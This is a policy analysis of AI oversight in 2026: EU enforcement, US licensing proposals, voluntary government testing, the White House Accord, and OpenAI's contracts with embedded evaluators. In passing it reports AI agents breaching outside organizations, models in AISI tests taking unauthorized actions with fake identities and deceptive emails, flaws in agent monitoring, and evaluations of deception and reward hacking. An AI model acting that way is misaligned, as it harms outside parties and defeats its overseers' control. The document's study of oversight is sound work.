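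The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) states the duty clearly. Independent experts drafted the Code, and developers may sign it to show how they comply. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They must give the evaluators adequate access, information and time. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days would be adequate for most evaluations. Developers may not store or analyze the evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission.

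The Code lets a developer go without an outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full risk assessment. This makes sense for a minor update, but the developer makes the comparison itself. The second is when the developer searches early and still cannot find anyone qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. With so few qualified evaluators, this could happen quite often, and a developer that offers little money or strict confidentiality terms will find fewer of them.

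The AI Office can at least see when a developer uses an exception. Signatories must send it a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report must include any reports from the outside evaluators or explain why there were none. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so a developer can release the model before anyone there has read it.

Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the evaluation duty. Meta refused to sign and was still the most prominent holdout in May 2026.

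A company that does not sign the Code must show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. Christoph adds that such companies can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Meta could argue that a strong internal testing team satisfies Article 55, but this will become harder to argue if nearly all its rivals use outside testers, because under the Act evaluations should reflect the state of the art.

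The Code is not a law, so the Commission can fine a signatory only for violating the Act. But Article 101 requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets the fine.

### What the Commission has done since August

Before August 2026, the European Commission relied on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access while Anthropic was still under pressure to do the same for Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said at the time that the new powers would secure access to Mythos if needed.

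The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers of the most advanced models protect them from theft, how much access outside evaluators get, and what developers do with outsiders' safety recommendations. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Mätzler writes that supervision had been very cooperative before the requests, and that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

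In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's security breaches. Anthropic had disclosed that its models attacked three outside organizations during tests. The Commission asked more questions on November 6. Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that newer models are harder to monitor.

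The Commission may soon open its first formal case. In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that it planned to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As far as anyone has reported, it had not yet used its power to demand access to a model, asked for a model to be withdrawn or fined anyone under these rules. The Commission is preparing to do more testing itself, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it is building secure environments for examining the most advanced models.

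The Act may not cover the breaches at all. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how far it applies. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. That would probably exclude the internal research model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face.

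Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could get around this by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That seems more promising for models that a company intends to sell, because the Commission expects developers to start assessing those during training. The argument looks difficult for a model that stays inside the company, and losing such a case would confirm that some of the most dangerous models are outside the Commission's authority.

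The Commission is also under political pressure from both sides. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal cases could increase the tension. According to Uuk, three campaign groups, supported by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, have urged the EU in an open letter to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The groups also want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims, because the strictest duties currently depend on developers' own declarations.

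### Approval before release

In the EU, a developer can release a model without permission, and the Commission has to act if something is wrong. Under a licensing system, the developer may not release the model until an authority approves it, as with new medicines.

The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. A Commission official who is unsure about a model has to build a case while customers use it, whereas an official in a licensing agency can withhold approval until the developer provides better evidence. Licensing also helps with detection. The authority would almost certainly notice an unlicensed public release, because nobody can secretly sell a frontier model to millions of people.

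Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* in September 2025. Their bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers would have to take part and hand over source code, training data and model weights on request. The department would test for dangers such as loss of control over a model or its use as a weapon by an adversary, partly in classified settings, and give the developer a written report. US government testers already examine some models before release, but only with the developers' consent.

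Under the bill, nobody could release such a model without complying with these duties, and each day of violation would cost at least $1 million. As introduced, the bill sets no safety standard that a model must meet, so a developer that cooperated fully and received an alarming report could still release the model. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and that plan could recommend a true license. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

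The minimum penalty is also too low to stop the largest companies. A developer with annual revenue of $47 billion takes in about $129 million a day, so it could ignore the program and lose less than 1% of its revenue, while a company with annual revenue of $500 million would lose almost three-quarters. A court could impose a larger penalty, but a ban on release would be much more credible with a penalty tied to revenue or an explicit power to seek an injunction.

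The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

### Whether licensing would work

Critics doubt that a regulator would know enough to decide which models are safe. The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 work in its safety unit, mostly people with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Department of Energy's laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's largest supercomputers. This would give it an advantage in some subjects, but it does not make the department an expert on whether a model is deceiving its testers.

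Lack of expertise is a problem for any regulator that tests models, but it does more damage under licensing. An inexperienced agency might hold back harmless models for months, or approve a dangerous one and give the public false confidence in it. But an agency can hardly learn to judge frontier models without testing many of them. This is a good argument for the order Hawley and Blumenthal chose, in which the department tests models first and Congress decides on permanent rules later.

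Of the objections to requiring approval, delay affects developers most directly. If a new model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year (an invented figure), each month of waiting would cost its developer more than $800 million in revenue. The public also loses when a useful model arrives late. Developers change their models often, so a rule requiring approval for every change could hold up a security fix.

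Congress could limit the delay by setting a deadline for the agency's decision. Under merger law in many countries, companies notify the authority and may go ahead if it does not object within a set time. A deadline would make licensing easier for developers to accept, but they could again release a model unless the agency objected, and an understaffed agency would let models through because it ran out of time.

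Licensing may also protect the companies that are already ahead. A large developer can assign lawyers and engineers to an application, while a new rival has to find the money for them before it has any sales. The bill's computing threshold removes much of this problem for now, since a company that can afford such a large training run can probably afford a government test. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will cross the threshold, and the test will be harder for them to afford.

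I think models used only inside the company are the hardest problem. The bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so a developer would need no clearance to let its own staff use a model. The department could probably still ask for the model's code and weights, because the duty to take part does not depend on a release, but the company could keep using the model in the meantime.

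Strict licensing could make this worse. A developer that expects a long wait, or a refusal, has a reason to keep its best model for internal research, where outsiders see less of it. A law could require approval for internal use or for large training runs, but violations would be harder to detect than an unapproved public release, which everyone can see. An agency would need inspectors, employees willing to talk, or data from computing suppliers to find out that a company was running an unapproved model on its own servers.

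## Voluntary agreements with governments

The US government tests many models before release, although no federal law requires developers to submit them. Developers submit them under agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department body that found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The United Kingdom has a similar body, the AI Security Institute (AISI). In 2026 the White House added two more voluntary arrangements: an executive order in June and an accord with six companies in September.

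### What early access involves

OpenAI and Anthropic reached the first such agreements in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

Under the agreements, CAISI can examine a model before and after its public release. Developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards or none, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. If a model refuses every question about hacking, testers learn how good its safeguards are, but not what an attacker could do after getting past them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the testing can take place in classified settings.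 By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

The announcement does not specify a minimum notice period before a release, the length of the tests, or rules on confidentiality or publication. It includes the number of evaluations but not their results. OpenAI published an account of the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but developers have less reason to describe flaws they cannot fix.

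The announcement also gives CAISI no power to delay a release. NIST writes of "voluntary product improvements", so a developer could launch a model even if the testers found problems. The government used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market, even though Anthropic had worked with CAISI for almost two years. CAISI had more influence once the controls were in force, when it tested the new safeguard. Its findings seem to matter most when another part of the government has a legal power and is willing to use it.

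The British institute also depends on consent, because no British statute obliges a developer to give AISI a model or to wait for its results. AISI can still get deep access. In cybersecurity tests in July 2026, it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol an internet connection and switched off key classifiers, the filters that normally catch dangerous activity. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the models then took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails.

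AISI disclosed this within weeks, which shows that a government institute can publish findings that embarrass both a developer and itself. AISI said the actions came from a few connected behaviors, and it is building new network controls and live monitoring. But the episode also shows that testers can cause the kind of harm they are testing for, a risk that the first section's decision rule leaves out.

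### The June order and its unpublished framework

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process for developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

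Accounts differ on when the 30 days end. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) puts them before public release. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (BGR and McDermott, 2026) places them before the developer gives the model to "trusted partners", organizations that get early access to strengthen their defenses. The two firms were advising clients on the details of the order, so their reading is probably more reliable. On that reading, if a developer releases a model in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the public would wait through both the government's 30 days and the partners' early access period.

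The order applies only to "covered frontier models", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic espionage, decides which models those are. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, the decision is based on a classified process for measuring a model's hacking abilities. A developer may therefore not be able to tell from public documents whether the order applies to its model.

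The order also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The accounting firm EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) says the government would probably need a new law to make the review compulsory, except for companies that sell to federal agencies.

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline and presented it to a group of companies three days later. Forlini reported that the White House had no plans to publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources. According to Nolan, the framework applies to closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

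Developers are to submit models in nearly launch-ready form, which lets officials test almost the same product customers will get. But a serious flaw found at that stage is expensive to fix, and the company can't easily use the waiting time for its own development work. Testers also have fairly little time, hardly more than the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice.

One reported condition goes further than anything in the Illinois Act. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the developer's own employees would have limited access. This would partially pause internal use, but it would come late, since the company might already have used a launch-ready model internally for months.

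### Open models and smaller companies

Nolan's sources say that the framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This gap is strange because testing before release matters most for models that developers cannot recall once people have copied them. The government can at least download and test open models without an agreement. That is probably the most it could do with models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which seem unlikely to volunteer for a review involving the NSA.

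Being left out spares companies that release open models a month of waiting, which could help them catch up with the leaders. But some of these companies fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that the government has in some sense approved. Companies that work with open weights also told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

Smaller developers also object to how the government settled the rules. Only a handful of companies were briefed on the framework. Semafor pointed out before the meeting that the others would have to decide whether to opt in to a process they could not read about. The list of trusted partners is also secret, although companies on it get early use of the most powerful models.

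There is a reasonable argument for keeping the tests themselves secret. If the NSA published its hacking tests, it might reveal what American spies know about other countries' computer systems, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on the published questions. This argument does not justify hiding who may take part, how long a review lasts or what happens after a bad result. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling".

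### What the White House Accord commits companies to

The Hugging Face breach and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta led to a broader promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, signed it on September 29, 2026, with six executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

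The accord consists mainly of four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
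- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Modest controls can pass the accord's audit if they are "operating as intended", much as a weak framework can pass the Illinois audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. The auditor's findings go to the board committee. None of the four layers requires the company to pause anything because of the findings or to publish them, so the accord is weaker than the Illinois Act on publication.

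The accord has no legal force. Its text describes what companies "should" do, though it also states that the signatories are "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

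The accord had no schedule for its first two months. The White House announced one after members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on December 3, Reuters reported. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its controls. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

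The auditors may start work a month before the companies have settled the standards. That could be useful if the auditors help to write them, but they would then later judge the companies by rules they helped write. Reuters gives no date for a first audit report. OpenAI may have the least left to do by December 31, since it has said that its embedded assessments, agreed in November, support the accord.

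### Why companies sign

None of these arrangements carries a fine for staying out, so the formal sanction S in the first section's decision rule is zero. A company that thought only about money would therefore join for the benefits or out of fear of a less formal sanction.

The most obvious benefit is avoiding stricter rules. Before the accord, a Quinnipiac University poll found that more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed tougher limits on AI. The accord let both Trump and the companies respond to this preference before the November elections without a new law. It does state that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Even then, the signatories would do fairly well, because Congress would start from a text they had already accepted.

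Developers also want the government as a customer. TechTarget warned that the June review might be an unofficial requirement for businesses with federal contracts. The review costs much less than losing a large contract, and procurement officials never have to put the requirement in writing.

Companies also had reason to cooperate for the sake of their reputations, especially after a summer of break-ins by their own models. Zuckerberg wrote that the accord should give people more confidence in the technology. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the June order.

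Governments can offer developers classified testing, which private evaluators can hardly match. A developer may not know whether its model has worked out something secret about a weapon, because the people who could recognize it are not allowed to discuss it with the company's staff. Government testers can check, and doing so confidentially lowers L, the loss from a damaging finding.

The companies may have had another reason to sign the accord. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the newsletter *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, suggests that this clause might let rivals discuss safety with less fear of antitrust law. That would help Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down together, but a document without legal force seems a weak defense in court.

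An agreement is less voluntary when the government can take the developer's product off the market. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the June process a "de facto licensing regime". That term is too strong if it means that developers need permission, since the order expressly says they do not. But every developer saw what export controls did to Fable 5, and a company might well submit its next model early to avoid a similar surprise.

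### What happens to a company that breaks its word

A company that withdraws from a CAISI agreement, skips the 30-day review or ignores the accord would face no automatic penalty. The administration could criticize it, give its contracts to a rival or look for a reason to use export controls. Because the response depends on what officials want at the time, companies can't predict it well and the public can't rely on it to make them keep their promises.

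The White House should be able to easily check whether six companies have hired auditors by the end of December. It is much harder to find out whether the controls work when the reports go to the companies' own boards. Trump has also compared the accord to a constitution, so he has little political reason to announce that a company has broken it. Outsiders may have a better chance of acting on a breach, because a company that misleads the public about its safety work can be sued for deception.

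### How companies treated the 2023 commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple signed later. The companies promised, among other things, to have internal and external experts test their systems, to share information about risks and to develop ways to detect AI-generated content.

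The companies kept some of these promises better than others. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, written after the 2024 election, cites a review by MIT Technology Review from that summer. The review found progress on red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find weaknesses), cybersecurity and watermarks for AI-generated content, but more left to do on public reports about what the systems could do and on channels for outsiders to report problems. Companies had thus done better at work they could do in private, which often served their own interests, than at promises that exposed them to outside criticism.

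Even the progress companies have made is hard to attribute to the commitments. FedScoop notes that the companies might have done the same work anyway, and there is no comparable group of non-signatories to measure them against. When FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises under Trump, only some explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which is not evidence that either broke a promise.

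Five of the accord's six signatories, all except xAI, had already promised outside testing in 2023. If the pattern of 2023 holds, they will set up the accord's internal teams and controls fairly reliably, but will need more outside pressure to carry out the external audit.

### Speed, secrecy and withdrawal

The best argument for voluntary agreements is speed. The White House had a signed accord ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. If the companies meet their December deadline, they will have external auditors a year before the Illinois audit becomes mandatory. The federal bills, meanwhile, are about to lapse. CAISI and the companies can also revise an agreement as models change, without waiting for a legislature.

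Agreements may even prepare the way for better laws, since they give government testers the experience that a licensing agency would need.

Secrecy makes these benefits hard to verify. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, complained that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only tech companies can read it. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to run the reviews so people can question them. Publishing the eligibility rules and a short summary of each review's result would answer much of this criticism without revealing classified tests.

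Selective participation is harder to solve. Companies have the most reason to join if they expect to do well in a test or need the government's goodwill. A reckless developer with no federal contracts has little reason to join, even though its models most need testing. Most leading American developers have joined, which limits the problem for now, but a voluntary process offers no way to bring in the next company that reaches the frontier and refuses.

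Either party can also change its mind. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience" before the accord endorsed them, then praised the companies for signing it. The administration reversed itself quickly and could do so again. The developers are just as free to leave, and they will be most tempted to when a review threatens to delay an important release.

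## Contracts that let outside evaluators into a company

The White House Accord calls for its signatories to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. Each company will have to agree with its auditors on what the auditors may see, which employees they may question and what they may publish. Such terms usually go into a contract, which a court can in principle enforce. OpenAI negotiated such terms with four research groups in November 2026, after its chief executive promised evaluators much more.

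### The pledges of September 2026

Outside evaluators used to see a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its agents and responds to warnings, which testers cannot learn from the finished model. Apollo charges for evaluations, so it gains if companies accept this argument, but the argument fits what happened at OpenAI.

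In September Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on September 12, according to thezvi. Taken literally, this would presumably let evaluators look through code, search old messages and ask staff why an alarm went off without clearing each step with a manager. In October METR suggested a more precise benchmark. According to Mother Jones, it said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools.

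Outsiders have examined at least one sensitive part of Anthropic's work since its pledge. On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. A story by the US public broadcaster NPR, carried by MPR News, cites the assessment as an example of what outside evaluators can reveal. The story does not say that embedded staff produced it, so the assessment is weak evidence on whether Anthropic has given anyone the access it promised.

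### What short visits to OpenAI produced

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach is a good test of what outsiders can do in a few days. OpenAI first gave the three investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, or at most 18 person-days. They still produced a long public account of a week that only OpenAI would otherwise have described.

The quality of the analysis suffered, however. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the AI agents they relied on for much of it often missed key details or gave wrong or overconfident answers. He also admitted that the investigators lacked good ways to understand what many agents do when they work together. More time on site would help with the agents' mistakes, since people could check more of the material themselves, but it probably wouldn't help much with understanding how groups of agents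 behave.

The investigators also knew which week to look at. Six days would be far too little time to search a whole company for a problem nobody had reported.

In a separate exercise from July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could use internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices stayed there. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, so readers could not tell how much was missing.

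### The four November agreements

OpenAI describes the November agreements as a first phase. The table combines terms from OpenAI's announcement, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| Assessor | Duration | Access | Main limits | Publication |
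|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, six people | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Agreed claims, models and periods only | Two public reports, after OpenAI's redactions |
| METR | Not announced | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run only; a second assessment still under negotiation | May publish findings, according to OpenAI |
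| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; raw chains of thought; selected safety tests; transcripts | OpenAI decides on any further access | Public report after redactions, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Not announced | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Few details announced | Will publish findings as work progresses; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

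The four groups have different jobs. METR will examine one large training run for misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It may set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a much broader survey. Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, which would also cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

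Goodfire studies how models work internally and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Thezvi thinks this looks like contract work for OpenAI, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. He also points out that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They are therefore not audits, which leaves a gap if OpenAI wants to use them to meet the White House Accord.

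### Who has the last word

Both sides have to agree on the scope of an assessment at the start, so either can refuse to sign. After that, OpenAI has most of the power. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo has somewhat better terms. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavorable. However, Apollo can hardly check OpenAI's reason for withholding information it hasn't seen.

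OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Some screening is reasonable, because companies fear that embedded staff could take secrets to a rival. But a company could also reject its critics by claiming they have a conflict of interest. If OpenAI rejects someone, Transluce can propose someone else or refuse to start. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. A cooling-off period could relieve much of the fear of leaks without giving the company a veto over individuals.

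The rules on conversations with employees are the most restrictive. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that both sides must keep a record of formal conversations. If an employee who is not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An employee who fears the company's reaction will probably stay away, so the assessors won't learn what that person knows.

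Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumors and honest mistakes. But when the only evidence is an employee's memory of a meeting, OpenAI effectively decides whether the public hears about it.

Evaluators can choose whether to accept payment from the companies they evaluate. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. Unlike Transluce, Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price, but it refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025).

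Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This second restriction matters more, because an internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If Transluce found a serious problem in a similar model, it could not mention the problem in its public report.

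The complete findings would still reach the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee that can halt releases. This protects against managers who want to keep bad news from the board, but it does not help customers, regulators or other companies that the model might attack.

Evaluators may also have to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's seven principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding about how managers behaved, because there is nothing to patch.

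If Transluce disagrees with a redaction or a refusal of access, it first takes the dispute to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee is more independent than the managers who made the original decision, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance. Under the terms Transluce describes, nobody outside OpenAI can overrule the committee.

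Those terms do not cover termination. Service contracts often let the customer cancel at short notice without giving a reason. Such a clause would weaken every other promise in the agreement, because the company could cancel if it disliked where an assessment was heading. Confidentiality obligations normally continue after a contract ends. In one of the excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, they last two years for ordinary information and, for trade secrets, as long as the information remains secret.

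### Apollo's dispute over scope

The first public argument over the November terms began within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training" (reinforcement learning), as quoted in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. According to Chen, the evaluators have transcripts, monitoring tools and contact with staff for the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Apollo can ask for more. He was disappointed that someone had tried to influence the decisions while talks were continuing.

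Part of the disagreement may be about timing, because OpenAI had announced an assessment in two stages. But Apollo is supposed to investigate four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use. Records from one training run could give Apollo some evidence of what that run rewarded, but not of what models did later, when employees used them for real work. If the access stays this narrow, Apollo will not be able to assess all four claims.

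Researchers at Nightingale, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, similarly predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Infobae notes that neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet judge who is right. Apollo's main leverage was complaining in public.

### The dismissed researchers and OpenAI's reply

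Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed say the November terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face breach. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

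The three have lost their jobs and may well resent the company, but Balesni's account is specific and fits the terms the assessors published. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed them for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the company was right, its remaining staff have a reason to be careful about what they tell Apollo, even if a contract puts them on the approved list.

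Other critics focus on assessors' limited access. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, although such conversations help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected to the lack of access to staff messages on Slack. Those messages could have helped an assessor find the warning signs that OpenAI missed before the July breach.

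OpenAI replies that it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. OpenAI also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

OpenAI's security argument is strongest for model weights and training methods, which a rival could copy. It is weaker for evidence about whether, for example, a manager ignored a warning. OpenAI could let assessors search messages about a particular incident on the company's own machines, after filtering out legal advice and personnel matters. OpenAI also defends itself by citing the lack of agreed standards. This explains why the first agreements are cautious, but not why Altman promised so much more two months earlier.

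### Reporting what the company refused

Evaluators have begun to write their own standard. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, which covers the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot in the final report, which will also state what access Transluce requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected Transluce's conclusions.

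Such a record helps readers interpret a reassuring result. A finding of no deception is stronger evidence if the evaluators read every transcript they asked for than if the company turned down half their requests. If several evaluators document their conditions in the same way, readers can also compare developers, and a company that refuses more requests than its rivals will look worse.

Transluce is using the AEF-1 standard to describe its access, but this does not oblige OpenAI to provide any. A developer and an evaluator could make the standard binding by writing it into their contract. Failing to meet its minimum conditions would then be a breach.

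Apollo has secured what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can say how the removal affects its conclusions. This is an improvement for evaluators since the summer, when METR and Redwood did not have this right.

### Who could sue over a broken promise

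Altman's pledge of employee-like access is probably not a contract. Under ordinary American law, a promise usually becomes binding when the other side gives or promises something in return, and nobody gave OpenAI anything for the pledge.

A public promise can occasionally bind a company. In 1892 an English court held the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company to an advertisement that offered £100 to anyone who, like Elizabeth Carlill, caught influenza after using its smoke ball as directed. The company had named a sum, told readers what to do to earn it, and claimed to have put £1,000 in a bank to show that it was serious. Altman, by contrast, asked nobody to do anything in return and named no evaluator who could claim the access.

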